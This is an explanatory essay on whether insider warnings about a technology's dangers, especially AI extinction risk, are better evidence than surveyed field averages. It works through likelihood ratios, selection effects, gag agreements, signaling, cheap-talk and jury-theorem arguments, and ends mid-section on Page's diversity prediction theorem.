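# Whether insider criticism of a technology is better evidence of risk than the field's average opinion

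## What is being compared

Most people who need to know how dangerous a technology is have to rely on experts, whose opinions reach them in two forms that often conflict. Individual scientists and engineers, some of them famous and some employed by the firms concerned, warn that the technology is more dangerous than people think. Survey researchers question thousands of people in the same field and publish the average answer, which can be much less alarming. Such conflicts have arisen over nuclear power, nanotechnology, spaceflight and genetic engineering, and the largest current one is over artificial intelligence (AI).

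Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for research behind modern AI, and both now warn that AI could end in catastrophe. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", and that Bengio told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Surveys of AI researchers give a different impression. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts, a research group that has polled published AI researchers since 2016, got a median answer of 10% in December 2024 for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan,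 Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe.

Hinton's 10% and the survey's 10% are estimates of different events. Hinton's is for everyone dying within ten years. The survey's general question set no deadline and also counted outcomes in which humans survive but lose control of their future, so a respondent who answered 10% there should give Hinton's narrower event 10% at most, and probably less. Hinton has also given a higher estimate. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish alongside their book on the dangers of AI, puts his "independent personal assessment" above 50%. How far Hinton's view is from his field's therefore depends on which of his estimates is compared with which survey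 question.

Paul Graham, the investor who co-founded the start-up fund Y Combinator, has offered a short argument for siding with the people who warn about AI. He wrote that AI risk is unusual because people with a good grasp of AI are "more worried" than those who "understand it poorly". A user of the forum LessWrong quoted the remark in a question titled *Is this true?* and said they had seen the claim before but never any direct data for it. The replies provided little. One person compared the 2022 AI Impacts result (a mean of 14%) with a poll in which 12% of Americans expected an extremely bad outcome, and saw no great gap. But the 14% is an average probability and the 12% is a share of people, so comparing them can't show whether there is a gap. Another person pointed out that someone who knows AI workers through a forum about AI danger, and everybody else through family, will find the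 AI workers more worried whatever is true of the profession.

Some data bears on the claim, but it is mixed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the least concerned AI experts were the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. That fits Graham's remark, though knowing the safety literature is not the same as understanding AI, and worried people have more reason to read it. On the overall balance of risks and benefits, researchers were less worried than the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of researchers thought the risks greater, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate official poll. So the claim may be true for some meanings of "understand" and "worried" and false for others.

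### Access, eminence and dissent

The phrase "insider critic" conflates access to private information, high standing in the field, and disagreement with the accepted view. In this report, an insider is someone with working access to a technology or to the organisation that builds it, whether or not they are well known. A leading practitioner is someone who ranks near the top of the field by achievement, with or without access to current systems. Insider criticism is a public claim, by an insider or a leading practitioner, that the technology is riskier than people generally accept.

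Jacob Coxon had access but no eminence. He was 27 and little known when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. Hinton is nearly the opposite. He left Google in 2023, and his authority rests on decades of published work rather than on current access to a laboratory. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who criticized nuclear power in the 1980s, had neither. He argued that reactors are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that serious accidents are bound to happen. He was not a reactor engineer or a physicist, so his criticism was not insider criticism by the definition above.

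Access matters because an insider may know facts that others lack. Eminence is evidence of good judgement on the technical questions that made the person eminent, but how well that judgement carries over to forecasting a technology's effects on the world is uncertain. Dissent by itself suggests at most that the speaker will tolerate some unpopularity, not that they have better information or skill. Some eminent insiders are not alarmed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses the danger. Since the survey median is 10%, he also dissents from his field, but in the opposite direction from the alarmed insiders.

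The field average is the mean or median answer in a broad survey of people who work in the field. It can suggest more agreement than exists. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or lower, and another quarter put it at 25% or higher. He observes that a layperson can usually rely on a consensus, but these researchers do not have one. The choice between mean and median also matters, because a minority with very high answers pulled that survey's mean up to 18%, well above the median.

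### Probability, worry and policy

A researcher could, without contradiction, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, name disinformation as her main worry because she meets it every day, and still want faster progress for the sake of medicine. How probable disaster is, what worries someone most, and whether to slow down are different questions, and much of the apparent conflict between critics and surveys comes from comparing an answer to one with an answer to another. Portfolio notes that the 3% who named existential risk as their top worry do not contradict a median probability of 10%.

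*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, shows that risk rankings can change with the question asked. Among 24 risks, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns but twentieth when they rated severity. Part of that gap may come from who answered, because experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their top concerns from the full list.

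Policy views are even less closely tied to estimates of risk. Half the respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10%, but 34% said that faster development would make them most optimistic and 34% said slower. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans across most tasks) was inevitable were more likely than those who doubted it to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry (5% against 1%). They were also more likely to agree that AI should develop as quickly as possible, though the 5% who named those worries may not be the same people who agreed.

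The best-known public warning leaves two of the three questions unanswered. The one-sentence statement of May 2023, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't give a probability or call for a pause. Hinton and Bengio could sign it along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

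Even two probabilities may not be comparable, because they can cover different periods or assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several insiders' figures. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% and names no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay suspects that some optimistic forecasts already assume that governments will step in. An imaginary forecaster might think disaster 60% likely if nobody acts and 2% likely if governments do, and be 90% sure that they will. Her overall figure would be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 8%. She would look fairly calm in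 a survey that recorded this figure, but an interviewer who asked about a world without regulation would hear 60%.

### How a warning should move a probability

Probability theory lets us compare a warning and a survey result by how much each should change a listener's estimate of the risk. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, or odds of 1:9. This is the prior, the probability the listener gives to the claim before seeing the new evidence. An insider then speaks out. How far the listener should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing this warning if the technology is dangerous divided by the probability of hearing it if the technology is safe. If such a person would speak out 30% of the time in the dangerous case and 10% of the time in the safe one, the ratio is 3. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability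 rises to 25%. If the insider were equally likely to warn in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and the listener should stay at 10%, however sincere the warning.

A reassuring survey works the same way. If a calm field average is three times as likely when the technology is safe, its ratio is one third, and it takes the listener back from 25% to 10%. To say that insider criticism is better evidence than the field average is therefore to say that its likelihood ratio lies further from 1. (One may multiply the two ratios only if the warning and the survey are independent of each other apart from their common link to the truth. Respondents who simply took their opinion from the insider would break that condition.)

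All this assumes that the listener knows what he or she has observed. Selection effects make that hard, because the opinions we hear are not a random draw from those that exist. Reporters cover the engineer who resigns in alarm and ignore the hundreds who stay. The listener has then learned only that at least one insider among many has given a warning, which might be almost as likely with a safe technology as with a dangerous one. Coxon wrote, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, the public also hears less worry from senior insiders than they feel.

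Surveys are also subject to selection effects. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many unworried researchers also declined, the published average risk estimate is too high. Career choice can also skew a poll of specialists. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* argues that people who think advanced AI is far off have little reason to become leaders in AI safety, so a poll of such leaders will mostly miss them.

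### Goldman's five sources

A layperson does not know the likelihood ratio of an expert's word. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

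Goldman thinks a novice will find it hard to judge experts by their arguments, because most of an expert's premises are esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check them. The novice can still watch the experts debate, and if one side answers every objection while the other does not, that is some evidence of greater expertise. This evidence is fragile, since a practised debater can look well informed. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are committed advocates of one side, nonetheless tell readers to compare the arguments about AI and judge for themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls settling the issue oneself extremely unpromising, because training gives the experts a large advantage. It also questions whether assessing the experts, as Goldman proposes, will reliably leave a novice with a better-justified opinion.

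Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show when agreement among more experts is not stronger evidence. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. The likelihood ratio for their joint belief is the ratio for X alone multiplied by a second ratio. The numerator of this second ratio is the probability that Y believes H given that X does and H is true, and the denominator is the probability that Y believes H given that X does and H is false. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities equal 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided that the rate does not depend on whether H is true. Even a thousand such followers would add nothing to the evidence from X's belief. Goldman's example is that creationists would not deserve more belief just because they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

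That argument applies to both camps in the AI dispute. Neither signatories who took their fear from Hinton nor survey respondents who took their calm from colleagues add much evidence of their own. The word "independent" in Hinton's higher estimate suggests that he had not yet adjusted it for the views of people who disagree with him. This matters because if an expert has already moved toward the field's opinion, an outsider who averages that expert with the field counts the field twice.

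Appraisal by other experts covers degrees, posts and prizes. Goldman treats these as another kind of agreement, because the people who certify a newcomer reward mastery of methods they think fundamental. The Turing Award for work on neural networks is strong evidence of its winners' skill in that field. But two of the three winners warn of the technology's risks and the third rejects their warnings, so the award can't be used to decide who is right about the risks.

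An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias shared by a whole discipline is harder to spot because it also affects the colleagues a novice would ask for a second opinion. Goldman mentions fields whose researchers habitually overstate their findings to win funding. In AI, one can suspect researchers of playing down risks that would embarrass their employers, and equally suspect safety researchers of exaggerating the risks their funding depends on.

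Goldman suggests that track record may be the best source of evidence about who is an expert. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether an eclipse would be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomer was right. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such questions right can infer that the person is an expert without becoming one. This test works poorly for human extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast. Outsiders instead have to look at related questions with known answers, such as whether experts' shorter-range forecasts about AI and earlier warnings about other technologies were correct.

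## How much a single insider's warning should count

The likelihood ratio of a warning depends heavily on how the listener came to hear it. For example, suppose a field has 5,000 insiders. Each has a 0.001 chance of speaking out against the technology if it is safe, since a few people will raise the alarm about almost anything, and a 0.005 chance if it is dangerous. A listener initially gives the technology a 5% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1:19.

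Suppose she picked one insider in advance, an old friend whose judgement she trusts, and the friend then warns of the risk. The likelihood ratio is 0.005 / 0.001 = 5, so the odds go from 1:19 to 5:19 and the probability from 5% to 5/24, or about 21%. That is a large increase for one person's warning. If the friend had stayed silent, the ratio would have been 0.995 / 0.999, or about 0.996, and her probability would still have rounded to 5.0%.

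Most people learn a critic's name only from the warning, so they know only that at least one of the 5,000 insiders has spoken out. If the technology is safe, the chance that all 5,000 keep quiet is 0.999^5000, or 0.7%, so at least one critic will appear 99.3% of the time. If it is dangerous, at least one critic is practically certain to appear. Hearing from at least one critic is therefore only about 1.007 times as likely if the technology is dangerous, which raises the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to 5.03%.

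Between these extremes, how much a warning should count depends on how many insiders the listener was watching when she heard that at least one had warned.

| Insiders watched | At least one warns if safe | At least one warns if dangerous | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.0 | 20.8% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 4.9 | 20.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39.4% | 4.1 | 17.9% |
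| 1,000 | 63.2% | 99.3% | 1.6 | 7.6% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | almost 100% | 1.007 | 5.03% |

A warning from someone on a short list is therefore nearly as informative as a warning from a single named person, provided the listener drew up the list beforehand. Someone who decided years ago to take Hinton's opinion of AI seriously, whatever it turned out to be, is near the top of the table. A newspaper reader who first heard of Coxon when he resigned is near the bottom, and should learn very little from the bare fact that an Anthropic employee quit in alarm, though what Coxon reported may still be informative.

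### Counting the critics

The number of critics tells the listener much more than the fact that there is one. She should expect 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 critics if the technology is safe and 5,000 × 0.005 = 25 if it is dangerous. When many people each have a small and independent chance of doing something, the number who do it closely follows the Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number, the probability of seeing exactly k critics is

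λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

The likelihood ratio for k critics is this probability with λ = 25 divided by the same probability with λ = 5:

(25^k × e^(−25) / k!) ÷ (5^k × e^(−5) / k!) = 5^k × e^(−20)

The k! cancels, 25^k / 5^k simplifies to 5^k, and e^(−25) / e^(−5) simplifies to e^(−20), which is about 1 in 485 million. Each critic multiplies the ratio by 5, just as the friend did, and the e^(−20) comes from all the people who could have spoken and didn't.

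The evidence is neutral when 5^k × e^(−20) = 1, which gives k = 20 / ln 5, or about 12.4. Twelve critics are therefore slight evidence of safety, with a ratio of 0.50, and thirteen are evidence of danger, with a ratio of 2.5. Fifteen critics give a ratio of 63, which raises the listener's probability of danger from 5% to 77%. Five critics give a ratio of about 1 in 155,000, which is very strong evidence of safety, even though a magazine profile of five frightened engineers would alarm readers.

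These results depend on the listener knowing how outspoken the insiders are. Suppose they speak out twice as often as she thinks, with rates of 0.002 and 0.010. The expected number of critics is then 10 if the technology is safe and 50 if it is dangerous, and the evidence doesn't favor danger until the 25th critic. Thirteen critics would worry her, even though that is close to what a safe technology would produce. Her mistake wouldn't change how much her friend's warning should count, because 0.010 / 0.002 is still 5.

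### Gags and persuasion

Some AI companies have used exit agreements that forbid criticism. If measures like these silence four in five would-be critics, the expected counts drop to 1 and 5, and the ratio for k critics becomes 5^k × e^(−4). For five critics, the ratio is 3,125 / 54.6, or about 57, which raises the listener's probability of danger from 5% to 75%, even though five critics would be overwhelming evidence of safety if everyone were free to speak.

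She may not know whether the gag exists. If she thinks it as likely as not, and no more likely with a dangerous technology than with a safe one, five critics give her a ratio of 0.98, which barely changes her estimate of the risk. She would expect five critics both from a safe technology with free speech and from a dangerous one with a gag, so she can't tell the two apart by the number of critics. If she is 90% sure of the gag, the ratio is about 8, so evidence about the gag can matter more than evidence about the critics.

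Employers may also be more willing to silence people when they have something to hide. If they impose gags in 80% of dangerous fields and 40% of safe ones, the discovery of a gag has a likelihood ratio of 2 by itself. A gag that deters all would-be critics equally cuts the friend's chance of speaking from 0.005 to 0.001 if the technology is dangerous, and from 0.001 to 0.0002 if it is safe. If she speaks anyway, the ratio for her warning is still 5.

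The Poisson formula also assumes that insiders make up their minds separately, but real critics read each other's essays and work in the same teams, and some persuade others. Suppose that critics always come in groups of five, with one person who reached the conclusion alone and four whom that person convinced. The expected totals are still 5 and 25, but the expected numbers of groups are 1 and 5. Twenty-five critics then count as only five independent events, and the ratio is 57 instead of about 600 million. Fifteen critics give 2.3 instead of 63. Ten critics give 0.46 instead of 0.02, which is much weaker evidence of safety. Persuasion brings the ratio closer to 1 whether the count suggests danger or safety, and a listener who ignores it will be far too confident in either case.

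Goldman's argument about followers implies that persuaded critics still add some evidence if they would have been harder to persuade about a safe technology. Suppose that a second engineer, shown the first one's argument, would join her 60% of the time if the technology is dangerous and 30% of the time if it is safe. The second engineer's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, compared with 5 for someone who reached the same view independently and 1 for a blind follower. Hinton and Bengio are a useful real example because the prize committee put them on a list of three before either gave his present warnings. At the invented rates, two independent warnings from a list of three would give a ratio of about 25. But the two men have worked in the same small research community for decades, so the right figure could be much lower.

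### What the speaker gains or loses

Sincerity has not mattered so far, because the two rates already covered everyone who spoke, for whatever reason. But a change in what people gain by speaking will change the rates. Suppose that warnings start to bring book contracts and a new career, and that this tempts an extra 0.004 of insiders to warn whatever they believe. The rates rise to 0.005 and 0.009, and the ratio for the friend's warning falls from 5 to 1.8. It now moves the listener from 5% to 8.7% instead of 21%. If the reward tempts an extra 0.02, the rates are 0.021 and 0.025, the ratio is 1.2, and she ends at 5.9%. (Sceptics who call the AI companies' own warnings marketing are in effect claiming that the reward is large.)

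Rewarding criticism also makes the number of critics weaker evidence of danger. With the smaller reward, the listener should expect 25 critics if the technology is safe and 45 if it is dangerous. Twenty-five critics would then be evidence of safety, with a ratio of about 1 in 200. Rewards for reassurance likewise make reassurance weaker evidence of safety. If insiders who own shares in a company would call its product safe whether or not it was, their statements have a ratio near 1.

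Penalties for speaking out can raise the ratio, but only if they deter insincere speakers more than sincere ones. Suppose attention-seekers make up half of the 0.001 who would warn about a safe technology, and the same 0.0005 would also warn about a dangerous one. A penalty that deters all of them and nobody else lowers the rates to 0.0005 for a safe technology and 0.0045 for a dangerous one. The ratio rises to 9, and the friend's warning raises the listener's estimated probability of danger to 32%. A penalty that deters sincere and insincere speakers in the same proportion leaves the ratio at 5, as the gag does.

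American law has a rule built on this idea. Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts, because the speaker took no oath and the other side can't cross-examine. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception for statements against interest. Under Rule 804(b)(3), the statement must be so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The speaker must also be unavailable as a witness, so the exception is a fallback for when nobody can question them directly. New Jersey Courts apply a state version that adds damage to a person's "social interest". That would cover an engineer whose colleagues stop speaking to her, a harm the federal rule doesn't list.

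In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how far to trust a statement when only part of it hurts the speaker. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted he was transporting it and told an agent that it belonged to a man named Williamson. He later refused to testify, and the trial court let the agent repeat everything he had said. The Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's interest covers only the individual remarks that damage the speaker. Harris's admission that he knew about the drugs hurt him, but naming a bigger offender might well have shortened his sentence. Justice O'Connor wrote that an effective way to lie is "to mix falsehood with truth", especially truth that incriminates the speaker. Four justices would have excluded all of Harris's statements,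 because they thought even his admissions were part of an effort to shift the blame.

Readers can better assess a resignation letter by considering what the writer gains or loses from each claim. Suppose an engineer writes that her own tests missed a serious fault, that her managers ignored her concerns, and that the industry needs outside auditors, a service she has just started a business to provide. The admission about her tests reflects badly on her. The complaint shifts blame to her managers, and the call for auditors could make her money. Her honesty about the tests is no reason to believe the other two claims.

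An insider's willingness to risk her job by giving a warning shows mainly that she believes it. The UNC School of Government's *Statement Against Interest* gives a slightly stronger rationale, that people don't say damaging things about themselves "unless satisfied for good reason that they are true". Someone who expects a statement to harm her does have a motive to check it first, but this helps only if she is able to check it. The rules of evidence deal with knowledge separately. In the text printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, Rule 602 limits ordinary witnesses to what they know personally, and Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. An insider who saw a test fail has personal knowledge of the failure. Her forecast that the technology will kill millions is an opinion, and being willing to lose her job over it doesn't make her good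 at forecasting.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed when a cost reveals something about the person who bears it. Suppose an employer can't tell apart two kinds of worker, one worth 1 and the other worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive kind 1 and the more productive kind 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got 1.5 units would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he does better to skip them and take 1. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer can now tell them apart, even though education in this example teaches nobody anything. If education cost both kinds the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

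A critic's hidden quality is sincere belief in the danger. Resigning can meet Spence's condition even though a fraud and a believer give up the same salary, because Spence counts psychological burdens as well as money, and an engineer who thinks her work may kill people bears such a burden if she stays. Suppose that resigning costs 4 units of pay, that it gives the believer peace of mind worth 2, and that the attention it brings is worth 3 to either of them. The believer gains 1 by resigning and the fraud loses 1, so only the believer resigns. If the attention is worth 5 instead, both resign, and a listener can no longer tell from the size of the sacrifice which of them is sincere.

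Speakers can give many warnings without losing anything, and economists call messages of this kind cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Sobel and Crawford (1982) studied an informed speaker and a listener who acts on the speaker's message. They found that a speaker whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's can still communicate, but only by indicating a range in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, the listener learns more when their aims are closer. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a speaker can reveal everything if the two have identical interests, but the listener learns nothing if their interests are directly opposed.

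Suppose, for example, that the true risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The listener wants to take precautions that match the risk, and the speaker wants precautions 0.1 higher. If the listener took every figure at face value, the speaker would add 0.1 to it, so the listener can't trust exact figures. But the listener can trust the words "low" and "high", divided at some boundary c. On hearing "low", the listener prepares for the middle of that range, c / 2, and on hearing "high", for (1 + c) / 2. A speaker who sees a risk of exactly c must have no preference between the two words, so the precautions that speaker wants, c + 0.1, must be halfway between the two responses. This gives c + 0.1 = (1 + 2c) / 4, so c = 0.3. "Low" then means a risk between 0 and 0.3, and "high" means a risk between 0.3 and 1.

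When a speaker leans towards alarm, the reassurances are more precise than the warnings. For a speaker who leans towards calm by the same amount, the boundary between reassurances and warnings moves to 0.7, so a warning places the risk in the top 30% of the range. A company that profits from public calm is therefore more informative when it says its product is dangerous than a campaigner who says the same, even if neither loses anything by saying it. In this example, a speaker whose lean reaches 0.25 in either direction can convey nothing.

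Real people seem to be more honest than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiments surveyed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), subjects persistently passed on more information than expected, a pattern called over-communication. One explanation is that most people dislike lying. In models that include this dislike, speakers exaggerate by a predictable amount, experienced listeners subtract it, and naive listeners are fooled. The survey also describes models in which a listener can learn the whole truth by playing two biased experts off against each other. On a single scale such as "how risky is it?", however, this can depend on the listener holding rather implausible beliefs about unexpected messages. A debate between an alarmed critic and a company spokesman may therefore help an outsider less than the theory first suggests.

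### The most alarmed of many

Even if every insider is honest, the most alarming warning can be far too high. Suppose that the best estimate from the available evidence is a 5% risk, and that all 5,000 insiders sincerely try to reach it. Suppose also that their errors are independent and, measured in the logarithm of the odds, follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 5,000 estimates will be about 3.7 standard deviations above the best estimate, which puts the risk at about 68%. The lowest will put it at about 0.1%. A reporter who interviews the most worried insider will hear from somebody who is honest and well informed but whose estimate is more than ten times too high.

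Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed what happens when any member of a group can act alone. In one example, scientists accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and reveals the discovery at a conference. In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an action with an independent error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one person wrongly sees a harmful action as good, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an action whose true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, p is about 16%, and the chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

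They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the goods are worth. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding below their own estimates. A potential unilateralist can make a similar correction by estimating the action's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it a bad idea. In one version of the model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait until the estimate exceeds 0.54, and if four can, each should wait until it exceeds 1.

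The unilateralist's curse is a result about action and applies only partly to belief. In the HIV example, one person's judgement settles the outcome for everybody. No single insider can settle what a listener believes, because the listener can ask the other 4,999 or allow for how extreme the speaker is likely to be. One remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for people to follow the group in what they do while keeping their own opinions, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". So the curse gives an engineer some reason to hesitate before she leaks a dangerous design, but no reason to stop thinking the design dangerous or to hide her opinion from a survey.

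Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg as an objection to their own advice. Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. If he had imagined a vote among everyone with access to the documents, he would probably have concluded he should keep quiet. They reply that a fairer vote might include outsiders, and that people may be more likely to remember lone action that turned out well than lone action that didn't. They also concede that their principle would make things worse in a group that already leans too far against acting alone, and a field that silences four in five of its critics could easily be such a group.

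Another assumption of the model is that people differ only in their random errors. But an engineer who has seen a test result that her colleagues haven't may be the most alarmed person in the field because she is the best informed. A listener who knows only that her estimate is extreme can't tell whether it reflects random error or better information. To find out, the listener has to ask what the estimate is based on.

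### Reasons and reputations

Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that once a critic has given her reasons in full, her standing should count for very little. In his example, a listener believes a famous geologist's surprising claim about rocks and doubts an equally surprising claim from a teenage delinquent. Both then present full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out. If the listener knows enough to follow the arguments, the geologist now has at most a minor advantage.

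Yudkowsky's explanation is that truth affects expert opinion through evidence. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. Someone who has already examined the arguments doesn't need the sign, so P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument). Yudkowsky compares this to a pavement that is slippery 90% of the time when a sprinkler is on. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night.

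In the invented field, the friend's warning had a ratio of 5 because it suggested that she had seen something worrying. Suppose that she publishes her reasons, and the listener judges that reasons of this quality are three times as likely to exist if the technology is dangerous. The listener should now replace the 5 with 3, since multiplying them to get 15 would count the same evidence twice. The listener's probability of danger falls from 21% to 3/22, or about 14%, even though the friend has retracted nothing, because her argument is fairly good but weaker than the listener had assumed. If the reasons had deserved a ratio of 20, the probability would have risen to 51%.

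This reasoning assumes that an expert's published reasons are everything that convinced them, which is seldom true. In the comments on the essay, a reader whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin objects that published arguments are often a small fraction of what convinced someone. Yudkowsky agrees, but maintains that people usually give authority too much credit when they can partly judge the arguments themselves. His essay also makes exceptions, because a good authority is more likely to know of counter-evidence that the argument leaves out, and because some steps in an argument depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire.

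Private data is the easier exception to quantify. Suppose the friend has also seen unpublished test results that, with the published argument held fixed, make her twice as likely to warn if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe. Her warning then multiplies the argument's ratio of 3 by 2, giving 6, and the listener's estimate rises to 24%. An insider's access therefore gives her warning some weight beyond her argument. Eminence without access adds less, at least for readers who can judge the argument themselves. On this reasoning, a machine-learning researcher who has studied Hinton's arguments should give little further weight to his Turing Award.

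Most people can't judge the case for themselves, so they don't meet the condition in Yudkowsky's example and still have to rely on authority. They may also not realize that they can't judge it. Another commenter, writing 17 years after the essay, observed that the audiences of popular cranks tend to believe, wrongly, that they can follow all the technical arguments, and concluded that many people now give authority too little credit. A single flaw can invalidate a long argument, and someone who has checked only half of it may have missed the flaw.

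A critic can reduce the need for trust by releasing the evidence she has seen. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't falsify it. An authenticated test log is close to verifiable disclosure, and it is about equally strong evidence whether it comes from a famous scientist or a junior engineer. But the critic still chooses which logs to release. Courts partly address this problem through Rule 705, which lets experts state an opinion without first giving the underlying data but allows the other side to make them disclose it on cross-examination. Newspaper interviews have no such rule, though a reporter can ask what the critic saw and who else could confirm it.

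An engineer with thirty years' experience may feel that a design is unsafe before she can say why, and she may be right. Others can't inspect this tacit judgement, and cross-examination will make it sound weaker than it is. Listeners can best judge it by how often her earlier hunches about similar designs proved correct, if anyone kept a record.

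## When the average of many experts beats one of them

The most alarmed person in a large field may be the one whose estimate of the risk is furthest off. Averaging everyone's estimates can reduce this error, because estimates that are too low offset those that are too high. How well this works depends mostly on how many mistakes the experts share.

The oldest theorem on the subject, from the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785, is about a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it assumes that the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and competent, which in the simplest version means that each has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of an odd number) is more likely to be right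 than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. If each expert is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 experts is right about 75% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

This result can fail if even a minority of the experts copy someone else's opinion. Suppose each expert in a very large field would be right 60% of the time on her own, but a fifth of them adopt the opinion of one admired colleague, who is also right 60% of the time. When the colleague is wrong, only the other four fifths can supply correct votes, and 60% of 80% is 48%, so the majority is wrong too. The majority is therefore no more reliable than that one colleague.

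Even without imitation, Condorcet's two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a fundamental tension between them, and Dietrich (2008) argued that no single notion of probability justifies both. Suppose that 80% of the questions a field faces are straightforward, and each expert has a 70% chance of getting such a question right. The other 20% are misleading, and each expert has only a 30% chance of getting one right. Experts are then right 62% of the time overall, so they are competent. But they aren't independent, because one expert's mistake is a sign that the question is misleading and that the others are probably wrong too. On any one question they may err independently, but nobody knows beforehand whether they are competent to answer it. The majority of a very large group will almost always be right on the straightforward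 questions and wrong on the misleading ones, so it will be right about 80% of the time, however many more people vote.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

For estimates on a scale, such as probabilities, the social scientist Scott Page popularized an equation that he calls the diversity prediction theorem:

(error of the average)² = mean of the individual squared errors − spread

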